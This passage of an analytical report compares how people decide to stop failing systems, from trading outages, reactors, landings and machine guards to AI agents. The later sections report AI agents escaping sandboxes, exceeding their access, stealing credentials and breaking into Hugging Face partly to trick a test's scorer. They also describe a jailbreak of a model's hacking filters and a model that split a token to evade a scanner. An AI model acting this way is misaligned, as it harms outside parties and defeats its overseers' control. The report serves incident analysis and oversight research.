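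The technology team looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse, because those servers then started running Power Peg too. The mistake was understandable, since the trouble had begun on the first day the new code handled these orders, and a rollback is a common remedy. Staff who replace a misbehaving AI model with an earlier checkpoint before they know the cause take the same risk.

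Knight's staff didn't need to find the cause before disconnecting the system from the market. The losses averaged about $10 million a minute. Even if the staff had been only 90 per cent sure that the trading was wrong, investigating for another minute would have been worthwhile only if disconnecting needlessly would have cost more than about $90 million. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect. Its order doesn't describe what staff said to one another, so somebody may have suggested disconnecting and met resistance.

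### Which failures training could have prevented

The best evidence that training helps comes from the workers who ran to restart Davis-Besse's emergency pumps. Two of them struggled with the steam valves, a job neither had done before, until a more experienced colleague arrived and opened one with a valve wrench. The NRC blamed too little hands-on practice at full steam pressure. The plant tested these valves monthly, but at low pressure and with a different shift each time. One of the pumps could have been ready about five minutes sooner if an experienced worker had been there from the start.

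Practice would probably also have helped the operator who pressed the wrong buttons. He had never started the system by hand, and the simulator he trained on didn't include it. But the button layout made his mistake more harmful. The plant's owner had told the NRC that January that the buttons needed improvement because an error could block the emergency water, and had scheduled the work for late 1986. Under a layout the owner was considering, the same mistake would have cut off only one steam generator.

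Pedal errors are harder to prevent through training, because drivers have already pressed the brake thousands of times. Manufacturers introduced a lock that keeps the car in Park until the driver presses the brake, and Schmidt and Young report that it reduced runaway starts by about 60 per cent. They treat this as proof that drivers had been pressing the wrong pedal. The drop supports that explanation, but the lock would also help with a faulty throttle, because a driver whose foot is already on the brake can hold the car more easily. In their study, 99 per cent of pedal errors occurred after the car had left Park, when the lock no longer helps. Drivers might still benefit from practising how to shift to neutral or switch off the car, whatever they think has gone wrong.

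Anyone can learn in a few seconds to hold down a start button, but only if someone tells them to. Saylor's 19 years of police service and training in high-speed driving would not necessarily have taught him how this button worked. A control that works differently in an emergency is a poor choice for a car that may be borrowed by people who don't know it, and for an AI system whose on-call responder may belong to another team.

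Written instructions seem to have helped the 737 MAX pilots only partly. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that told pilots to set the cutout switches and leave them set for the rest of the flight. Four months later the Ethiopian crew set the switches but apparently did not leave them set. Practising with all the alarms going off might have led them to use the switches before the aircraft was so far out of balance. Even with practice, they would have needed a different control to disconnect MCAS and keep the motor.

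Knight could have trained its staff to disconnect first and investigate afterwards, but it also needed an automatic stop. It had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but it had not connected the $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated to anything that could halt trading. Those positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew evenly over the 45 minutes, they passed the limit in about one second, before anyone could have understood what was on the screen. At that rate, a person who disconnected the system after a minute would still have prevented nearly 98 per cent of the build-up.

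## How often stop controls are used in ordinary operation

Accident reports leave out most of the people who stopped in time, so measuring how often people use stop controls requires counts from ordinary operation. Airlines have such counts for landings, and safety specialists have estimated how often factory workers disable the guards on their machines. In 2026 Anthropic published figures on how people supervise its AI agents.

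### Landing from an unstable approach

Pilots who are unhappy with a landing approach can go around, which means climbing away and trying again. Airlines generally require a go-around if the approach is unstable below a set height, often 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast, is sinking too quickly or doesn't yet have its wheels and flaps down.

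Blajev and Curtis (2017) write in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, that 3.5 to 4 per cent of approaches are unstable and that crews land anyway in 95 to 97 per cent of these. At 4 per cent, a million approaches would include 40,000 unstable ones, and crews would abort the landing and go around in only 1,200 to 2,000 of them.

The project surveyed 2,340 pilots to find out why. In the previous five years, about half had both gone around from an unstable approach and landed from one. The researchers randomly chose which of the two events each of these pilots would describe.

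| | Pilots describing a go-around | Pilots describing an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the instability as risky or unmanageable (scale of 1 to 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Agreed with the company's go-around rules (1 to 6) | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Felt that company pressure to land influenced them (1 to 4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Felt that pressure from colleagues to land influenced them (1 to 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
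| Said their company reprimands pilots for going around | 7% | 4% |

Most pilots who landed thought the approach was manageable. Few of them, or of the pilots who went around, expected a reprimand for going around, so fear of punishment explains little of the low rate of go-arounds. Prompting from colleagues seems to have mattered more. Across the whole survey, 56 per cent of pilots who described a go-around remembered somebody prompting the crew to make one, compared with 13 per cent of those who described a landing.

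The random choice determined which event the pilots described, but not what they had done in it. The events had also happened about three years earlier, on average, and a pilot who landed safely may remember the approach as less risky than it seemed at the time.

Pilots remembered most of the landings as normal and seldom reported a hard touchdown or trouble controlling the aircraft on the runway. A crew that is slightly too fast at 1,000 feet can often slow down in time, and a long, dry runway leaves room for error, though the rules usually apply the same limits to a short, wet one. Blajev and Curtis acknowledge that the Foundation's own guidance may encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk, and they propose new criteria. Pilots also reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits.

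However, a pilot can land safely even when going around would have been the better choice. Suppose 1 unstable landing in 10,000 ends in an accident that costs $100 million, and a go-around costs $5,000 in fuel and delay. The stop threshold is then an accident risk of 1 in 20,000, so the pilot should go around every time. But a pilot who made 12 unstable landings a year for 30 years would have a 96 per cent chance of never having an accident, and might reasonably conclude that the rule was too strict. It would be if a go-around had more than half the accident risk of an unstable landing. The 3 per cent rate doesn't show whether pilots are right to continue, because that depends on the relative risks of landing and going around in the same conditions.

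Many airline managers don't know how often their crews go around when the rules require it. Of 128 managers in a separate survey, 54 gave a figure based on their company's flight data, and on average they put compliance at 44 per cent. Some may work for unusually careful airlines, and a couple of airlines told the researchers that their crews almost always comply. If those airlines are right, a rate of 3 per cent is not inevitable, though the researchers don't explain how the airlines achieved their higher rates.

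### Repair crews who hand jobs back

Many employers in dangerous industries tell workers that they may stop any job they consider unsafe. For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), one of the researchers spent three months observing a water utility and rode along with six crews who repaired leaks and burst pipes.

The crews stopped often. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs, and on more than half of the days observed, a crew left at least one job for somebody else to finish. Most of these stops had little to do with immediate danger. Crews stopped because they lacked the right equipment, needed more people, would have had to work past the end of the shift, or would have cut off customers' water around dinner time. The researchers counted all of these as stops, so the figures don't show how often people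 refuse unsafe work. These stops can still prevent injuries, because a larger crew with better tools is less likely to get hurt.

The crews found stopping easy because it was an ordinary part of the work. The dispatchers expected some jobs to come back and could usually send another crew. Operators didn't have to justify stopping, and they knew of colleagues who had stopped because of tiredness without getting into trouble. They were less willing to stop if a customer had no water, if they had already dug a hole, or if no other crew was free.

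A study of one company can't show how much its managers' response raised the rate. But Havinga and colleagues describe earlier focus groups in which workers said support from managers and teammates made stopping easier. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* mentions a survey in which many employees elsewhere feared retaliation if they stopped a job.

The company's safety checklists had much less effect. Crews were supposed to cancel a job if they couldn't meet every requirement, but all except one crew said some requirements were impossible to meet. Cancelling would have achieved nothing, since the next crew would have had the same problem. The researcher saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement. An operator realised that a job was beside a railway and needed a railway observer, and stopped without opening the checklist.

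Ines would be in a similar position to these crews if she could freeze the agents and hand the run to a security team, which could restart it after dealing with the stolen password. She wouldn't lose the night's work.

### Machine guards that workers disable

Many factory machines stop automatically when somebody opens a guard or breaks a beam of light. Workers sometimes disable these safeguards, for example by fitting a spare key that makes an open guard register as closed. In doing so, they decide in advance that the machine should keep running when its designers wanted it to stop.

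*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) examined how common bypassing was in German metalworking. The full report, published by a predecessor of DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's public accident insurers, includes estimates from 940 safety specialists, inspectors and others. On average, they estimated that workers had permanently or temporarily bypassed almost 37 per cent of safeguards. Inspectors also examined about 200 machines, but they completed a questionnaire only if somebody had disabled a safeguard, so those visits can't show how common bypassing was.

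DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a later survey of 839 people from many industries. They estimated that workers disabled safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, permanently on 10 per cent and only for certain tasks on the rest. This estimate is about a quarter lower than the earlier survey's, but the two aren't directly comparable because the earlier survey covered only metalworking and asked about safeguards, not machines. In wood and metalworking, the closest comparison, the new estimate was 39.6 per cent. Most respondents nevertheless believed that the practice had become less common over the previous decade.

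Both surveys collected opinions, and the later one recruited people through trade fairs, journals and social media. Respondents who had seen a bad accident may have been more willing to take part. The figures are good evidence that the practice is widespread, but the true share could be, say, 15 or 40 per cent rather than 27.

In the earlier survey, 43 per cent of the reasons people gave concerned saving time, raising output or pressure to work faster. In the later survey, 63 per cent of respondents said workers disabled safeguards when finding and clearing faults, and about half said they did so when setting up or repairing the machine. Workers often need to watch the machine move during these tasks, and some machines provide no safe way to do so. More than a fifth of respondents had seen the manufacturer's own staff disable a safeguard. Respondents thought workers seldom disabled light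 beams and similar devices, which get in the way less than a guard that must be opened and closed.

Respondents estimated that workers disabled safeguards on 33 per cent of machines where managers tolerated it, and on 22.9 per cent elsewhere. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Otto, 2022) also reports more accidents where managers were tolerant. Managers' attitudes may well affect what workers do, but the comparison can't show by how much. Each respondent judged both the managers and the machines, and a manager may tolerate a disabled guard because nobody can repair the machine with the guard working.

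### Approving and interrupting an AI agent

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can approve each action before the agent takes it or let the agent act without asking. They can also interrupt it while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that as people gain experience, they approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with around 750 sessions. New users interrupted 5 per cent of turns (stretches of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds long), and experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent.

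Fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less oversight. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in an afternoon. One user clicks "approve" on each one while reading email. Another lets the agent act without approval but checks its work every ten minutes and corrects it twice. The second user is supervising more closely.

The rise in interruptions fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have always differed from those who gave up. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help.

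Approval also comes before an action, whereas an interruption may come after it. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions its models take in other companies' software are irreversible, so a late correction is usually good enough. But at that rate, an agent that took 200 actions would take one or two that nobody could undo. Interrupting it afterwards would not restore deleted emails like those the AI researcher Summer Yue lost.

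A high approval rate is equally hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests to act, though they reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. If only 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who refused every dangerous request and nothing else would still approve 99.9 per cent. Testing whether users are paying attention requires showing them requests known to be dangerous.

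During programming sessions with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary approval request on each tester's screen with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The share fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so people may be more careful at work. But the decline suggests that asking for approval more often can make each approval less useful.

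Users also switch off the checks, as factory workers do with machine guards that slow them down. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the agent's permission checks bypassed. Anthropic has since made an automated check the default on its individual and team plans. In the same test, that check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic profits when agents can work longer without asking for permission, which is a reason for outsiders to repeat the test, but the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large to dismiss.

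These figures come from one company, and the most detailed ones mainly concern programmers, who can test an agent's work before using it. People who use agents for legal or medical work may find mistakes harder to spot.

### Why an interruption is not an emergency stop

Anthropic also analysed 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent, the user wanted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also commonly interrupted because they had received enough help, wanted to do the next step alone or had changed the task. Most of these users were directing ordinary work, although an agent that is "doing too much" could be dangerous.

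An interruption is also much easier than an emergency stop. The user normally owns the task, needs nobody's permission and can tell the agent to continue a few seconds later. Ines would have to cancel another team's run, losing a night's computing, and find every copy of the model. A user who interrupts 9 per cent of turns might still hesitate in her position. Frequent interruptions may make stopping feel normal, as happened with the water crews, but nobody has shown that the habit carries over to a stop that costs other people money.

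Agents also stop themselves. Claude Code pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when the agent recognises that it is unsure what the user wants, but it wouldn't protect Ines's company from agents that kept using a stolen password without asking anyone.

AI companies could measure how often people use emergency stops more directly by recording every alert that met their written criteria for a shutdown, whether somebody stopped the system, and how long it took. If responders stopped the system after only 3 per cent of these alerts, they might be complacent or have good evidence that most of the alerts were harmless, or the criteria might be too easily met. Investigating a random sample of the runs they allowed to continue would help to distinguish these explanations, as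 long as the sample included runs in which nothing appeared to go wrong.

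## OpenAI's July 2026 incident and the decisions to stop or carry on

OpenAI's July 2026 incident is a rare case in which outsiders can compare the warnings an AI company received with what its staff did about them. In its technical report and a post published the same day, OpenAI describes four occasions when staff noticed agents getting around their restrictions. The agents carried on after the first two. After the third, staff took an internal service offline, but OpenAI restarted its tests two days later. Staff began shutting the tests down only after the fourth, and by then the agents had broken into another company.

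OpenAI meant its sandboxes to keep the agents apart from one another and, in many runs, off the internet. But all the agents could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied the software packages they needed. On May 12 an agent left a note there asking other agents for a file it lacked. Within two weeks agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to the internet. They had a strong incentive to look for help, because some of their tasks were probably impossible. In ExploitGym, the hacking test at the centre of the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and agents rarely gave up.

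### The warnings before the restart

In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told. Nearly six weeks later, the leaders handling the next stage of the incident still didn't know about the message board.

On Saturday, June 27, a security tool warned that something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. They apparently missed that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run was not required.

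Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff "determined" this, but OpenAI writes that they "advised" it. If they only advised, someone else may have had the authority to decide, but OpenAI doesn't identify anyone. It doesn't give the staff's reasons either. They may have found the behaviour unsurprising because ExploitGym asks agents to hack software. They also had no precedent to alarm them, since OpenAI knows of no earlier case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation.

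The agents kept working for another week. On June 29 they gained a lasting ability to run their own commands inside Artifactory, and late on July 4 their heavy use crashed it. While restoring the service on July 5, responders found signs that an intruder had taken administrator-level control. They took it offline that day and revoked the agents' passwords. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 UTC on July 6, about five and a half hours after responders opened the incident.

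OpenAI's staff were willing to shut something down when the evidence looked like an ordinary security breach. The earlier signs were stranger because they involved test agents talking to one another. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and this may be why the earlier signs led to so little action.

### The restart and the attack on Hugging Face

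Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI approved the restart of experiments on July 7. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had closed the security flaws it knew about, and on July 6 three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service had failed.

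The repair held for only a few hours after testing resumed. The earliest runs the investigators examined began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7, and OpenAI's timeline shows agents back on the internet at 00:06 on July 8. They had a new message board later that day. Rebuilding Artifactory had wiped the old board but hadn't changed the models. OpenAI had trained the main model, a research prototype, while agents had the first message board and internet access.

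On July 11 agents obtained passwords from Hugging Face's systems and began running commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how ExploitGym was scored so they could trick the scorer.

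Nobody at OpenAI decided to let the attack continue, because nobody there knew about it. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company learned of the breach about a week afterwards. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests.

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven the investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents ended their runs, but they don't know what, and OpenAI's timeline lists no staff decision that would explain it. The remaining agents kept collecting passwords and copying code for about another day, until Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

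Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had more reason than most companies to check whether its own tests were responsible, because it had found an intruder in control of an internal service twelve days earlier and some of its staff knew that agents had been reaching the internet.

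### Five and a half hours on July 19

After July 13, the agents turned to OpenAI's own network. An alert reached the company on Sunday, July 19, at 12:03 UTC, shortly after 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool raises an alert about unusual account activity connected with Artifactory |
| 14:43 | Agents have stolen access passes and used cloud accounts to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring |
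| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine outside their isolated environment |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account for Artifactory |
| 17:00 | Agents control parts of the test that other agents connect to |
| 17:34 | Agents solve the task that the test had set |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

The responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. OpenAI doesn't say when somebody first read it, or how much of that time the responders spent investigating, deciding or finding the right control. It says only that staff later traced the alert to ExploitGym. All three alerts, on June 27, July 5 and July 19, came on weekends, but OpenAI doesn't say how many people were on duty, so we can't tell whether that slowed the response.

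The delay gave the agents time to gain most of what the table lists. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind its most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If someone had seen this alert at once and followed that rule, they would have paused the activity at about 12:33, two hours before the first of the table's later entries.

Some of the agents active that day ran on a different internal model. They found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, which were still there after the earlier runs had been ended, and used them to regain administrator access. Similarly, stopping Ines's agents would not have cancelled the job that one of them had scheduled for dawn.

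### Finding every copy

Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI also blocked all runs of ExploitGym that day. Its staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its own investigation.

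By July 23 staff had reported that every job using the prototype's family of models was shut down. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it. OpenAI doesn't explain why, if the earlier report was complete, there was anything left to stop except the derived models. The checkpoint that staff had overlooked ran until July 29, nine days after OpenAI linked its models to the attack, though OpenAI doesn't report any harm from it.

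Each of the seven steps in a shutdown has a counterpart in OpenAI's account.

| Step | Date | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the danger | July 8–13 | Nobody at OpenAI saw the agents attack Hugging Face |
| Diagnose it | July 5 | Leaders knew of a compromised service but not of the agents' message board |
| Decide to stop | June 27 | On-call staff advised that the run could continue |
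| Have the authority | June 27 | OpenAI doesn't say who could have ordered a stop |
| Work the control | July 19–20 | Responders began stopping runs on the first day and had blocked new ones by the second |
| Confirm that every copy has stopped | July 23 | Staff reported a complete shutdown but had missed a checkpoint |
| Keep the system stopped | July 7 | OpenAI restarted the tests with the same models |

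OpenAI again failed to diagnose the problem on July 17, when it asked about its own data instead of its own agents. Failed diagnosis may also explain much of the delay on July 19. The only recorded case in which staff considered stopping a run and advised against it was on June 27.

### If OpenAI had stopped the run on June 27

By the time the on-call staff gave their advice, they knew the alarm was real. Agents were scanning the network and using an internal service in ways nobody had intended. The staff still had to judge whether this could lead to serious harm. At the 0.4 per cent threshold from the earlier invented example, they should have let the run continue only if they were more than 99.6 per cent sure that it wouldn't cause such harm. They already knew that the agents were moving through the network, so it's hard to see how they could have been that confident.

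But a stop that day would not necessarily have protected Hugging Face. The agents that attacked it belonged to new runs that started on or after July 7, and cancelling the June run would have left those runs on the schedule. A stop would have kept the June run's agents from gaining lasting control of Artifactory on June 29 and probably from causing the crash on July 4. However, responders discovered the administrator-level takeover while recovering from that crash. If staff had cancelled the run and investigated no further, the accounts that agents had created on June 26 might have remained for the next run to find.

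A stop would have protected Hugging Face if it had led to a proper investigation. The old message board was still intact, and anyone who read it would have found agents sharing ways to reach the internet. Staff would then have had ten days to warn the leaders who later approved the restart. This is plausible because people usually have to explain why they cancelled another team's test, but not why they let it continue. One reason for doubt is that a team had already seen the same behaviour in late May, and the information hadn't reached those leaders.

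OpenAI says the monitors it now runs on agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so this attack would be easier to detect than a new kind. The alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI had an alert and a partly correct diagnosis on June 27, two weeks before the breach, but the run continued.

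### If OpenAI had not restarted on July 7

The case against the restart is stronger. All the runs that the investigators linked to the attack of July 11 to 13 began after OpenAI resumed testing. Without those runs, the attack would almost certainly not have happened.

Whether a pause would have prevented a later attack depends on what OpenAI would have done with the time. The agents got back onto the internet by exploiting a flaw that OpenAI didn't know about, so waiting a week and then running the same tests on the same service would probably have led to the same result. After July 20, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment and required stronger isolation. Those changes would have closed the route the agents used, although agents this persistent might have found another.

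Suppose, again using invented costs, that a two-week pause would have cost $10 million and an escape $500 million. If a pause were certain to prevent the escape, the stop threshold would be 2 per cent. If it had only an even chance of preventing the escape, the threshold would be 4 per cent. OpenAI had just discovered that an intruder had controlled an internal service during its tests, so 4 per cent would have been an optimistic estimate of the chance of another serious breach.

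Another argument for resuming was that OpenAI runs these tests to find out how dangerous its models are and which safeguards they need, so a long pause could leave it less prepared to release a model safely. This argument has some force for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and which OpenAI has released. It is much weaker for the prototype that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

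The people who approved the restart seem to have lacked information that others in the company had. The late-May team had seen the message board and the internet access, the June 27 responders had seen agents moving through the network, and the July 5 responders had found the administrator-level takeover. Anyone who knew all of this would have had good reason to think the agents themselves were the problem and that repairing one service wouldn't solve it. At Marshall, too, the operator who restarted Enbridge's pipeline said nobody had told him about the previous shift's alarms.

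OpenAI's accounts of what its staff knew are hard to reconcile. Fortune (2026), reporting on a talk that OpenAI executives gave in early August, wrote that the company had discovered its models' messages in early July and revoked the agents' ability to post them. Three weeks later OpenAI wrote that the leaders handling the incident hadn't been aware of the message board, and that clearing it was a side effect of rebuilding Artifactory. Some responders may have known about the messages while their leaders didn't. But if the people who approved the restart knew, their decision is much harder to defend.

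### OpenAI's verdict and what outsiders checked

OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. Its technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its post from the same day says they "should have". The post also attributes the incident partly to weaknesses in how staff responded to early warnings and passed them on. OpenAI doesn't say which signal should have led to which action, so it hasn't said outright that the June 27 advice or the July 7 restart was a mistake.

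The outside investigation can't settle that question, because it was about the agents. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI in July and August and agreed with the company to investigate seven questions. These covered which models took part and what instructions they had, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test contributed. None of the questions concerned why staff stopped a run or let it continue. The agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's own investigation, safeguards and planned remedies, the events in May, and the attack on OpenAI's network after July 13.

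The agreed period began on June 26, so it included the June 27 decision, but nearly all the records the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. They saw only one agent's transcript from before OpenAI wiped the message board. They relied on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical steps between June 26 and July 6. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers to understand the agents' behaviour and the data. They didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out and didn't try to confirm its claims.

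Their evidence about the agents is much better. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, although they needed AI agents to analyse most of this material and warn that those agents made mistakes. They accepted no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The public has little evidence about the decisions OpenAI's staff made besides the company's own account, which it wrote after it knew how the incident ended.

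That account also left out an earlier incident. Nolan (2026) reported in September that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it. According to a timeline by the software developer Willison, the agents began posting on May 24. A human moderator noticed the spam on June 2 and started deleting it, but the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16. The edits stopped on June 22, and Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down, but there was another burst on July 1 and 2. If he is right, somebody at OpenAI stopped a group of misbehaving agents five days before the on-call staff advised letting another group continue.

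## Other AI systems that were shut down, paused or recalled

On June 12, 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department forbidding it to give foreign nationals access to them. By about 10 p.m., nobody outside the company could use either model. This shutdown and several others since 2025 differ in who made the decision, what delayed it and whether the system stayed off.

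### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, and released Fable 5 to the public with filters that block requests for help with hacking. Researchers at Amazon found a way around those filters, known as a jailbreak. Amazon told Anthropic about it, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US treasury secretary, as Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026).

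The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a US official said the government spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and didn't describe the threat. In both accounts, Anthropic kept the models running until it received a legal order. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed.

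Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50 p.m., three and a half hours after the letter arrived, as IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) records. At 9:26 p.m. Amazon, which also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, told customers that Anthropic had asked it to cut off all users in all regions, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Nobody has publicly explained the delay. Anthropic may have spent part of it arguing with officials or working out how to comply.

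Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that barring these employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### Was the order justified?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. By Sacks's account, the order was a reluctant last resort. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

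Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws, all already known. It later tested other models on the one flaw that Fable 5 had shown how to exploit, and all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

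If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable 5 averted very little harm, because attackers could have got the same help elsewhere. Suppose the withdrawal cost Anthropic and its customers $300 million, and a cyberattack using Fable 5 would do $30 billion of damage. Withdrawal is then worth its cost if the chance of such an attack is above 1 per cent. But if attackers could do 95 per cent of that damage with other models, withdrawal would avert only $1.5 billion of damage, and the threshold rises to 20 per cent.

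The government's better argument is that one jailbreak makes others more likely, and a broader jailbreak could expose abilities that only the Mythos models had. Anthropic expects somebody to find such a jailbreak eventually. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (Just Security, 2026) notes that the government published neither its order nor its evidence. The stop looks unnecessary on the public evidence, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back.

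The order is also relevant to Newman's proposal to let an independent body decide when to stop an AI. The government, which lost no revenue by stopping, acted about a day after Jassy's warning, faster than the company did. But it was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and critics suspected that it was punishing the company. Sacks denied this. An outside decision-maker without a company's motives for continuing can still have its own motives for stopping.

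### Eighteen days without the models

Some customers had to change very little. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, disabled Fable 5 and switched agents that used it to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8. Its notice stayed open for almost 19 days, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). At Netlify, which hosts websites, customers' requests to Fable 5 failed, as Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) shows. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), a British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had also been using the model. It had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that businesses had built on for a year would have disrupted them far more.

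Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. On June 26 the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which numbered more than 100 according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. This scale might have shortened the argument on June 12, when one side was describing a cyber weapon and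 the other a routine programming task.

The stop stayed in effect for as long as the government wanted. Maintaining it was easier than in OpenAI's July incident because Anthropic was closing a service and knew where customers got access to it, and nobody had reported escaped agents with stolen passwords.

### Two pauses that OpenAI chose

OpenAI voluntarily paused the internal model that thezvi wrote about. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that its staff were alarmed because the model could work on one problem for a very long time and kept trying when earlier models would have given up.

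In one test, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The test's public instructions were to post them on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted them there. In another case, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model. The model got around the scanner by splitting the token in two and rejoining the halves later.

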